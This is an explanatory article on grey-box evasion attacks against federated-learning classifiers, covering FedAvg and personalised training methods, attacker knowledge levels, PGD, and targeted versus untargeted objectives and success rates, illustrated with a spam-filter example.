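# Grey-box evasion attacks on federated models: targeted and untargeted

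## Federated learning and attacks on trained classifiers

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train a machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each participant, or client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the clients' models. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction on Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri voice recognition and shared credit models among financial institutions as working examples.

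Federated learning keeps clients' data apart, which has privacy advantages, but it also gives every client a copy or close variant of the model that the other clients use. A client can mount an evasion attack by finding a small change to an input that makes its own copy give a wrong answer, then sending the changed input to someone else. The attacker is often in a grey-box position, with some useful knowledge of the victim's model but not all of it. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one.

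Suppose several thousand people train a spam filter together. Each person's mail program trains on the messages its owner has marked as spam, and those messages stay on the owner's machine. If one of these people is a spammer, they can use their own copy of the filter to craft messages that get past it, then mail them to the other participants. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) describe this kind of attack in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*.

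### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google. Many variants have followed, but methods based on FedAvg are still the most widely adopted, according to Xiong and colleagues. Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

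1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$ for round $t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own data for one or more passes. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are.
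3. The client sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server. The data stay where they are.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the returned models, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

The average in the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the clients in the average. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 messages, their models count for 10%, 30% and 60%.

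Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not obviously produce a useful model, so McMahan and colleagues tested it on two models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a separate set of 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed poorly. When they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either parent. FedAvg relies on the second case, since every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

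At the end of plain FedAvg, every client has the same model, so the spammer in the example already has the victim's filter and doesn't need to guess anything about it. Grey-box attacks arise when clients' models differ, and the main reason for letting them differ is that clients' data differ.

### Data that differ from client to client

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client holds a random sample of all the training examples. Real clients' data are usually non-IID. For example, a dentist and a student get different mail, so a mail filter that suits one may suit the other badly. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish skew in the labels (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), skew in the inputs (phones that photograph cities or countryside) and skew in quantity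 (devices with more or less storage).

A few research datasets are already divided by person. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, has one client per writer. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note that its users vary widely in handwriting style and amount of data. But most popular datasets were not made for federated learning, so researchers have to split them artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of digit images by label and divided it among 100 clients so that most had images of only two digits. In one configuration, FedAvg then took more than 200 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with about 20 for a random split.

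The more common approach today uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. The experimenter draws a list for each client (say, 60% cats, 30% trucks, 10% frogs) and fills the client's dataset to match. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* that all clients have the same mix of classes as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and each client holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. They tested FedAvg with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With five clients taking part in each round, accuracy fell to around 35% as the skew increased, whereas ordinary training on pooled data reached 86%. This early result is for a basic version of FedAvg. In the same experiments,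 adding momentum on the server (a running average of past updates) kept accuracy above 75%.

Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall share of each class, which is 0.1 when there are ten equal classes. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which describes $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe heterogeneity, gives each class the full $\alpha$. With ten equal classes, its $\alpha = 0.5$ is therefore the same setting as $\alpha = 5$ in Hsu and colleagues' convention. This matters when comparing attack results because the skew in the data affects how much the attacker's and victim's models differ.

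### Why clients end up with different models

When clients' data differ a lot, a single shared model can fit many clients poorly. Researchers have developed several training methods to address this. Most give each client a personalised model, a version of the jointly trained model that is related to the other clients' versions but not identical.

FedProx is the mildest change. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, observed that clients with unusual data can drift far from the shared model during local training, which makes the average unstable. In FedProx, client $k$ minimises its ordinary loss $F_k$ plus a penalty for moving away from the model it received:

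$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

A larger $\mu$ holds the client closer to the shared model. With $\mu = 0$ and every client running the same amount of gradient descent, the method reduces to FedAvg. The server still averages the results, so FedProx on its own produces one global model rather than a personalised model for each client. Clients use different models only if they predict with their locally trained copies before the next average replaces them. Xiong and colleagues assume that clients do this in their study of attacks, where the attacker's and the victim's parameters need not match.

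In local fine-tuning, each client takes the finished global model after the last round and trains it a little more on its own data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) says the method is popular because it needs no change to the federated training. Fine-tuning often works; for example, *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), on recognising human activities, reports higher average accuracy on clients' own data afterwards. But a single client has little data, so the model can overfit. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on other clients' data fell steadily as fine-tuning went on, even with lower learning rates or a penalty like the one in FedProx.

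Other methods keep part of the network private. The early layers of a neural network typically turn a raw input into useful features, and the last layers turn those features into a label. *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) presents FedRep, in which the clients train the feature layers $\phi$ together, but each client $i$ has its own final part, or head, $h_i$. Its prediction for an input $x$ is $h_i(\phi(x))$. In each round, the client adjusts its head, then the shared layers, and sends only the shared layers to the server. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) describes this kind of division as widely adopted. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes the reverse arrangement, LG-FedAvg, in which the early layers are private and the clients share the last ones.

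FedEM deserves more detail, because Kim and colleagues built their attack experiments on it. Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*, start from the assumption that each client's data are a mixture of a few underlying kinds of data, in proportions that vary by client. The clients jointly train $M$ complete models, called components (three in most of their experiments). Client $t$ then predicts with a weighted sum of the components' outputs:

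$$h_t(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{tm}\, h_{\theta_m}(x)$$

Here $\theta_m$ are the parameters of component $m$, which all clients share, and $\pi_{tm}$ is the weight of that component in client $t$'s model. Each client has its own weights, which add up to one. For example, the first component might have a weight of 70% in the dentist's spam filter and 10% in the student's.

In each round of FedEM, the server sends all $M$ components to the clients. Each client estimates how likely each of its training examples is to belong to each component, based on the client's current weights and how well the component predicts the example's label. For each component, the average of these estimates becomes the client's new weight. The client then trains every component on its data, counting each example more heavily for the components it probably belongs to, and returns the components to the server for averaging.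 The weights never leave the client, so an attacker who took part in the training has every component of the victim's model and lacks only the weights used to mix them.

Marfoq and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. The figures below are average test accuracies on clients' own data, measured in 2021.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (80 clients) | FEMNIST (539 clients) |
|---|---|---|
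| Each client alone | 70.2% | 71.0% |
| FedAvg | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| FedProx | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| FedAvg, then local fine-tuning | 82.3% | 75.3% |
| FedEM | 84.3% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, which fits the later findings on overfitting. FedEM performed best on both but required roughly three times the computation and communication. Clients thus have good reasons to personalise that are unrelated to security, and any protection against a fellow client's attacks is a side effect.

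### Adversarial examples, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. The alteration is usually one that a person would overlook or not mind. Spammers were altering emails this way by hand long before spam filters were trained with federated learning. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes two standard tricks, misspelling suspicious words ("che4p" for "cheap") and adding words typical of legitimate mail.

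The attacker cannot change the message without limit. A spam email rewritten as a note about lunch will get through, but it will not sell anything. Researchers express this limit as a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. For a spam filter that checks which words are present, the budget can simply be the number of words the attacker may change. For images, it is a limit on the size of the difference between the original $x$ and the altered version $x'$:

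$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Two common measures of that size are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An $\ell_2$ budget therefore permits large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them. Kim and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 and the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which changes the input in small steps that increase the model's loss. Whenever a step would exceed the budget, PGD moves the input back within it.

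Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly. Suppose a spam filter correctly labels 950 of 1,000 ordinary messages. A spammer alters 1,000 spam messages, changing at most five words in each, and the filter still catches 200 of them. Its clean accuracy is 95%, and its robust accuracy is 20% for that attack with a budget of five words. A better attack or a larger budget might lower the robust accuracy.

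Clean accuracy and robust accuracy each mean little alone. A filter that marks everything as spam would catch every altered spam message but would be useless. More often, a model has high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 0.93 for a FedAvg model and a robust accuracy of 0.00 when one client attacked another. They calculated the first figure on the victim's own images and the second on altered versions of the attacker's images, so this is not strictly a before-and-after comparison, but the gap is so large that the difference hardly matters.

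### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack happens after training and does not change the model. Most research on attacks in federated learning concerns poisoning, in which a malicious client interferes with the training itself. The client might mislabel its own data or send the server doctored parameters. The server averages the client's parameters into the shared model and sends the damaged model to every client. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that poisoning dominated the papers they reviewed, especially those from 2023 and 2024.

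Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with evasion because both end with a specially prepared input. In a backdoor attack, however, the attacker first poisons the training so that the model works normally except when an input contains a particular trigger. Our spammer could label hundreds of spam messages containing an odd phrase as legitimate, wait for the shared filter to learn the pattern, and then put the phrase in every advertisement. The phrase would not work against a filter that the spammer hadn't tampered with during training.

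A server can look for poisoning by comparing the updates that clients send and discarding unusual ones, but it cannot detect evasion this way. As Kim and colleagues point out, the attacker can do all the work on their own machine after training ends, and may have participated honestly until then. Evasion also requires only one client. Xiong and colleagues note that studies of poisoning often let the attacker control between 10% and 25% of clients, which for Google's keyboard could mean over ten million users.

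### Two meanings of "targeted"

The words "targeted" and "untargeted" have different meanings in work on poisoning and work on evasion. In work on poisoning, they describe the attack's effect on the model. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2026) defines untargeted attacks as those that reduce the overall quality of the learned model, and targeted attacks as those that make it misclassify samples into a class the adversary wants. In work on evasion, the words describe the attack's effect on how the model classifies one altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose.

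Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe an untargeted attack in which the attacker feeds noisy data into the training of a medical diagnosis model, which can then assess patients incorrectly. This can affect patients who have had no contact with the attacker. In an untargeted *evasion* attack, the diagnosis model is sound, and the attacker alters one scan so that the model gives any incorrect result for it.

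For the targeted case, the same survey describes a client that relabels stop signs as speed limit signs in the training data of a driving system. If the attack works, cars that use the model may misclassify ordinary stop signs. A targeted evasion attack would instead alter a single stop sign so that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign, without changing how the model classifies other stop signs.

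In a filter with only two labels, spam and legitimate, targeted and untargeted evasion are the same, since there is only one wrong label to give. They differ once a mail program sorts messages into, say, personal, work, receipts and spam. A spammer who wants the message to land among the receipts has a harder task than one who only wants it out of the spam folder.

"Targeted" also has other meanings. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), on Android malware, calls an evasion attack targeted when it is aimed at a specific machine. Xiong and colleagues call the victim a "targeted client", although the attack they analyse is untargeted in the sense used here. Papers also define success rates differently. Zhao and colleagues define theirs as one minus the poisoned model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, so a high value means that the model misclassifies many ordinary inputs. In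 an evasion study, the attack success rate can be high even though the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs is unchanged.

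## What a grey-box attacker knows

### White-box, black-box and grey-box access

A spammer's chance of getting past someone else's filter depends partly on how much they know about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that sorts attackers by their knowledge. The current edition, NIST (2025), defines three levels:

- A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged) and the training settings. This is a very strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case.
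- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. They may have query access, which means they can send the model inputs and see its answers.
- A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. For example, they might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. They might also have data from the same distribution as the training data.

Since grey-box access covers a wide range, NIST refers readers to a more detailed scheme by Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* The scheme describes an attacker along the four dimensions that form the acronym: features (which features of an input they can see), algorithms (what they know about the learning algorithm and its parameters), instances (which training examples they have) and leverage (which features they can change). A spammer, for example, might be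 able to change every word of a message but not the reputation of the server that sends it. Suciu and colleagues wanted a common scheme because papers used the existing labels inconsistently. In one study, a "black-box" attacker knew all the features that the victim's model used, while in another the attacker had only the raw data.

In federated learning, the training method largely determines what one client knows about another's model. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *pFedDef*, an earlier version of the study of internal evasion attacks described above, give each method a level:

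| Training method | What a client knows about another client's model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | All of it, since both have the same model | White-box |
| FedEM | The shared components, but not the weights that mix them | Grey-box |
| Each client alone | None of the parameters, since clients share nothing | Black-box |

These labels don't quite match NIST's. A FedAvg client knows the model's parameters but not the other clients' training data, and NIST lists this combination as an example of grey-box access. Clients who train alone could also count as grey-box, because they may know each other's architecture. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, all 40 clients used the same architecture.

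For evasion attacks, however, Kim and colleagues' labels are more useful. An attacker who uses PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how the loss changes as each part of the input $x$ changes. Computing it requires the model's parameters $\theta$ and the correct label $y$. An attacker who has $\theta$ doesn't need the data used to train the model, so a FedAvg client can compute the victim model's gradient exactly.

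With FedEM, the hidden part can be very small. If there are three components, the attacker lacks only two numbers, because the three private weights add up to one. Those numbers can still matter. Suppose the dentist's filter gives the components weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the spammer's gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The spammer writes a message that the components rate as spam with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The spammer's filter then computes

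$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.39$$

and lets the message through if its threshold is 0.5. The dentist's filter computes 0.71 and blocks it.

But the spammer also has each component separately, and can keep editing the message until all three score it below 0.5. Any weighted average of those scores is also below 0.5, so the message would then get past every client's filter. Hiding the weights protects the victim only from messages that fool some components and not others.

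### Internal and external attackers

An internal attacker is a current or former participant in the federation, while an external attacker has never taken part. Kim and colleagues note that earlier defences against evasion in federated learning mostly assumed external attackers who knew nothing about the clients' models. In their experiments, such defences were much less effective against internal attackers.

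However, an external attacker can sometimes know as much as an internal one. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that a company may install the final model on hundreds of millions of devices. Someone who fully compromises one of those devices has white-box access to the model, even if the device never took part in training. If every user has the same model, the spammer can install the finished mail program instead of taking part in training.

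An attacker who takes part in training also sees the versions of the model that the server sends in the rounds they join, and has data they know helped train it. In a personalised system, they get a model that shares parts with the victim's. An outsider could install the program and extract the shared parts, but would not have the training data.

### The attack step by step

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and when they act. Here, the attacker is a client who wants another client's finished model to misclassify an input, either with a particular wrong label or with any wrong label. They know the task, their own data and their own version of the model. They can change inputs that the victim's model receives after training, an ability NIST calls testing data control. Like every client, they could also tamper with their training data or their updates, but this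 attack doesn't require it.

Xiong and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, which would work as follows for the spam filter:

1. The spammer joins the federation as an ordinary client. They install the mail program and receive the current model.
2. They train honestly, with correct labels and genuine updates. This is in their own interest, because a properly trained copy is a better guide to what other people's filters will do.
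3. They take a spam message and change it, within the perturbation budget, until their own copy classifies it as legitimate. Their copy is the surrogate, the model that stands in for the victim's. All of this happens on their own machine.
4. They send the message to the victim, whose mail program runs it through the victim's filter. If the attack transfers, the message reaches the inbox.

The spammer doesn't need feedback from the victim during the third step, and can send the finished message to thousands of people. If some of their filters catch it, it goes to the spam folder, as it would have without the attack.

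The server's checks for unusual updates cannot detect this attack, however sensitive they are, because the spammer trains normally on correctly labelled mail and sends the same updates they would have sent with no attack in mind. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about attackers who behave well throughout training.

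In some systems, the server cannot inspect individual updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained some models for its Gboard keyboard with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the average update without seeing any single client's. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to screen clients for poisoning. It does not affect an evasion attacker, whose updates would pass the screening.

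*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a recent survey by P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), wrongly describes internal evasion in a summary table as manipulating training data to deceive the model and other clients. Its main text correctly places the attack at test time and cites Kim and colleagues. Someone who relied on the table might try to stop the attack by cleaning the training data or filtering updates, but neither would work.

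### Different kinds of partial knowledge

Kim and colleagues' attacker has a personalised model related to the victim's. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who has some of the training data but cannot read the model. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) consider an attacker who can read all of the model except some early layers, which the device keeps in a protected area of its processor. Partial knowledge also arises in vertical federated learning, where each party holds different information about the same people. For example, a bank and a shop with customers in common might each run one part of a joint model.

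| What the attacker has | What is hidden | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| A related personalised model (Kim and colleagues) | The victim's private weights or layers, and the victim's data | Grey-box |
| Some of the training data (Li and colleagues) | All parameters, possibly the architecture, and the other clients' data | Black-box |
| The model without its first layers (Queyrut and colleagues) | The parameters and gradients of those layers | Restricted white-box |
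| One party's features and its part of a vertically split model | The other parties' features and their parts of the model | Varies |

An attacker who has only data must build a surrogate model. In Li and colleagues' version, the attacker controls several clients, pools their data and trains the surrogate from scratch. Like all clients, these receive the shared model from the server during training, but the attacker never inspects it. The attacker can train the surrogate in the ordinary way, or divide the data among simulated clients and imitate federated training, which makes the surrogate more like the victim's model.

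It helps the attacker that the victim was trained on these examples. Surrogates that Li and colleagues trained on new data from the same distribution were less effective. Surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different classes, worked poorly against a model trained on CIFAR-10. An outsider who gathers similar data is therefore at a disadvantage compared with a client.

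The attacker in Queyrut and colleagues' study has the opposite problem. They have most of the model and can run inputs through it, but they cannot complete the gradient calculation. If $u$ is the output of the hidden layers, the chain rule gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u L$$

The attacker can compute $\nabla_u L$ from the visible layers, so they know which changes to $u$ would increase the loss. The hardware hides $\partial u / \partial x$, so they don't know which changes to the image would produce those changes in $u$. Queyrut and colleagues protect only a few layers because the secure memory on many devices is too small for a large model.

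In all three of these cases, the attacker can see and alter the whole input, but a party to a vertically split model cannot. The bank, for example, can change only its own part of a customer's record, so what Suciu and colleagues call its leverage is limited, as well as its knowledge.

One paper can also use different labels for the same attacker. Xiong and colleagues call their setting black-box in the threat model, because the victim's parameters may differ from the attacker's, but gray-box in the experiments, because the attacker uses their own local model as a surrogate. Gray-box fits NIST's definitions better, since a client whose model came from the same training knows a good deal about the victim's model. Results from two papers are comparable if their attackers have the same information, even if the labels differ.

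### Can clients read the model?

What a grey-box attacker knows depends largely on whether a client can read the model on its own device. Kim and colleagues and Queyrut and colleagues assume that it can, and the latter imagine a client copying the model from the device's memory. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that companies usually encrypt or encapsulate the training software, so taking part in training does not give a person usable access to the model. Their main example is Gboard. To get its model, they say, an attacker would have to hack the app or intercept and decrypt its communication with the server, which they consider impractical.

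Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word prediction network from the Gboard app. They described its layers and 9,502-word dictionary, and used its parameters as the starting point for experiments on recovering what people had typed. An evasion attacker mainly needs the finished model, and this one was in an app that anybody could install. Their work doesn't show that an ordinary user could extract the model, or that anyone can read every intermediate version during training.

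Google also appears not to treat its finished models as secret. In the company's account of its system, Zhang and colleagues write that many more parties may access the final models after public deployment. Google therefore applies its strongest privacy protections to models that go back to users' devices, so that the parameters reveal little about any one person. The system also checks that clients are genuine and encrypts messages in transit. These measures make it harder to run fake clients or eavesdrop, but the phone still needs a usable copy of the model to train it and make predictions. The account dates from June 2023, and Google may have changed the system since.

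*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* makes a similar point about clients in general. Anyone with full control of a client device can inspect everything the server sends it, including the model, though secure hardware may limit what they see. The survey also notes that restricting access to the parameters may hinder evasion by making it harder to search for inputs that cause unexpected outputs. Even then, an attacker can often reconstruct the parameters from the model's answers to queries.

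Li and colleagues are right that reading a model on a locked-down phone takes work, and that some attackers won't be able to do it. Their data-only attacker describes those people reasonably well. But it would be unwise to design a system on the assumption that nobody can read the model, especially since the Gboard example is evidence against it. The assumption is even weaker when the clients are organisations. A hospital that trains the model on its own servers, with software its staff can inspect, already has access to the parameters.

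### Clients who leave, query or collude

A client who leaves a FedAvg system at round 200 of 400 has an old version of the shared model, which makes them a grey-box attacker unless they can get the final one some other way. Clients who never leave may also have an old version, because the server sends the model only to the clients it picks for each round. With FedEM, a client who leaves early has old components, so they lack the final components as well as the victim's two free weights.

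Xiong and colleagues explicitly allow the attacker to be a former client, but their theory does not fully cover this case. They bound the distance between the attacker's and the victim's models, and the proof assumes that both clients started the latest round from the same global model, so the term containing their initial distance is zero. For a client that left many rounds earlier, that distance would generally not be zero, and the bound would be looser.

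Training data do not go out of date in the same way, because examples that helped to train the model in its early rounds remain part of its history. Li and colleagues therefore included attackers who take part in only some periods of the training. They also included attackers who don't know the victim's architecture.

A client may also be able to query the victim's model. NIST treats query access as a capability, separate from what the attacker already knows, so a client with a related model is still a grey-box attacker when they start sending queries. But the answers can fill in what they are missing. Suppose the spammer has the final FedEM components and the dentist's filter reports its exact spam probability for any message. Each answer gives one equation in the unknown weights:

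$$\pi_1 h_1(x) + \pi_2 h_2(x) + \pi_3 h_3(x) = h(x)$$

The spammer can compute $h_1(x)$, $h_2(x)$ and $h_3(x)$ and reads $h(x)$ from the filter's answer. Because the weights add up to one, two suitably chosen messages are enough to solve for all three weights. The spammer then has the dentist's whole model and is a white-box attacker. If the filter reveals only "spam" or "legitimate", finding the weights takes more queries and gives approximate values.

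In practice, the spammer may not see the filter's answers at all. Opening a second account would not help much, because that account would have its own personalised filter rather than the dentist's. An attacker who starts with no model also needs far more queries than one who already has a good surrogate. Li and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, so an attacker would need 500 queries to have the victim's model label as many images as one client holds. They add that many services charge for queries or look for suspicious patterns in them.

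Several clients may also work together. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to three attackers. Each attacker had data from a different one of the three underlying distributions that FedEM assumes. The attackers each computed a perturbation for the same input, then used the average. Larger groups succeeded more often against ordinary FedEM. The group is still a grey-box attacker because no member knows the victim's weights.

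A group's gain depends on what its members can pool. Under FedAvg, they all have the same model, so pooling their models adds nothing. If clients have private final layers, each member contributes layers that the others have not seen. Li and colleagues' attackers gain more directly, because each additional client adds training data for the surrogate. With FedEM, the members have the same components and differ only in how they weight them, so a single client can imitate the group by changing the weights on its own copies.

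## Untargeted and targeted attacks defined

An attacker first has to decide which wrong labels they would accept. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, express untargeted and targeted attacks as two versions of the same problem. In both, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ and that gets a label from a set of acceptable labels $T$:

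$$f(x') \in T$$

$f(x')$ is the label the model gives to $x'$. In an untargeted attack, $T$ contains every label except the correct one, $y$. In a targeted attack, $T$ contains only the label $t$ the attacker chose. In the earlier example of a mail program with four folders, $T$ would contain personal, work and receipts for the untargeted attack, and only receipts for the targeted one.

Some papers use other names for these goals. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, calls them error-generic and error-specific evasion. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) makes the same distinction and uses "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

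### The two objectives

Most small changes to an input do not change the label the model predicts, so an attacker who looked only at the label would learn little from a failed attempt. The loss is a better guide because it changes gradually. Attackers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to label $y$. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows as the probability falls.

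In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss on the correct label as far as the budget allows:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

In a targeted attack, they lower the loss on the chosen label:

$$\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', t)$$

Suppose the mail program gives a spam message the probabilities in the top row below, and the spammer tries two different edits.

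| Message | Spam | Personal | Work | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Edit A | 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% |
| Edit B | 35% | 10% | 5% | 50% |

Edit A raises the loss on "spam" from 0.36 to 0.92, and the message goes to the personal folder. The edit succeeds as an untargeted attack. But the loss on "receipts" is still 3.00, so a spammer who needs that folder has made no progress. Edit B lowers the loss on "receipts" to 0.69 and succeeds for both goals.

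Changing the loss does not always change the predicted label. If an edit to a spam message lowers the predicted probability of spam from 95% to 60%, the loss on "spam" rises tenfold, but the message still goes to the spam folder. An untargeted attack succeeds only if at least one wrong label scores higher than the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the attacker's chosen label scores higher than all the others.

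### The PGD updates

PGD can pursue either objective. The attacker starts from $x$, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats a small update. For an untargeted attack, the update is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

and for a targeted attack it is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^{k} - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, t)\right)\right)$$

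The sign function keeps only whether each part of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. $\Pi$ projects the result back into the budget. In a grey-box attack, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the attacker's surrogate.

The untargeted update adds the step to raise the loss on the correct label, and the targeted update subtracts it to lower the loss on the chosen label. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) points out that the label and the sign both change, and changing only one would make the attack fail. Adding the step for the chosen label would move the input away from that label, while subtracting the step for the correct label would make the model more confident in the right answer. Some papers include the change of sign in the step size. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image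 classifiers* (2021) uses a single formula for both attacks, with a positive $\alpha$ for untargeted and a negative $\alpha$ for targeted.

Kim and colleagues took ten untargeted steps with $\alpha = 0.01$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a step that changes each of them by 0.01 has an $\ell_2$ length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. Ten steps in the same direction would have a total length of about 5.5, so the projection would shrink every change by the same factor to bring the total down to the budget of 4.5.

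The gradient also shows where an untargeted attack is likely to end up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, write it in terms of the scores $z_j$ that the model computes for each label before converting them to probabilities:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j$$

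Moving along this gradient lowers the correct label's score and raises the wrong labels' scores, with the most weight on wrong labels that already have a high probability. An untargeted attack therefore tends to end at a nearby class, as *Wild Patterns* illustrates. A targeted attack uses the same formula with $t$ in place of $y$ and the sign reversed, which raises the chosen label's score and lowers all the others. The chosen class may be much further away.

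### Success rates and how they are related

The attack success rate depends on the goal as well. Suppose the attacker alters $n$ inputs and sends them to a victim whose model gives the labels $f_v(x'_i)$. The two rates are

$$\text{untargeted: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f_v(x'_i) \ne y_i\right] \qquad \text{targeted: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f_v(x'_i) = t_i\right]$$

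where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy is one minus the untargeted rate on the same altered inputs. It is not one minus the targeted rate, because an input can also get a wrong label that the attacker did not choose.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports a targeted attack on a defended image classifier. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6% of the altered images and the correct label to 0.6%, which leaves 0.8% with some other wrong label. This remainder is small because the attack nearly always produced the chosen label, but it could be large in a weaker attack. A model could even misclassify every image while the targeted success rate is 0%.

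There is a simple relation between the best possible results for the two goals. For a fixed model and budget, an untargeted attack on an input can succeed exactly when at least one wrong label is within reach. If some allowed change gives the input a wrong label, an attacker who had chosen that label would have succeeded with the same change. Conversely, any success for a chosen wrong label is also an untargeted success. Let $R_t$ be the share of inputs that can reach label $t$, and $R_{\text{any}}$ the share that can reach any wrong label. For every $t$,

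$$R_t \;\le\; R_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \sum_{j} R_j$$

Suppose that, of 100 spam messages, an attacker can get 30 into the personal folder, 20 into work and 10 into receipts. An untargeted attack can then succeed on between 30 messages, if the two smaller groups lie entirely within the largest, and 60, if no message can reach more than one folder. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) likewise derives untargeted success from targeted results. It counts the wrong classes each image can be moved into, and the untargeted attack fails on images with a count of zero.

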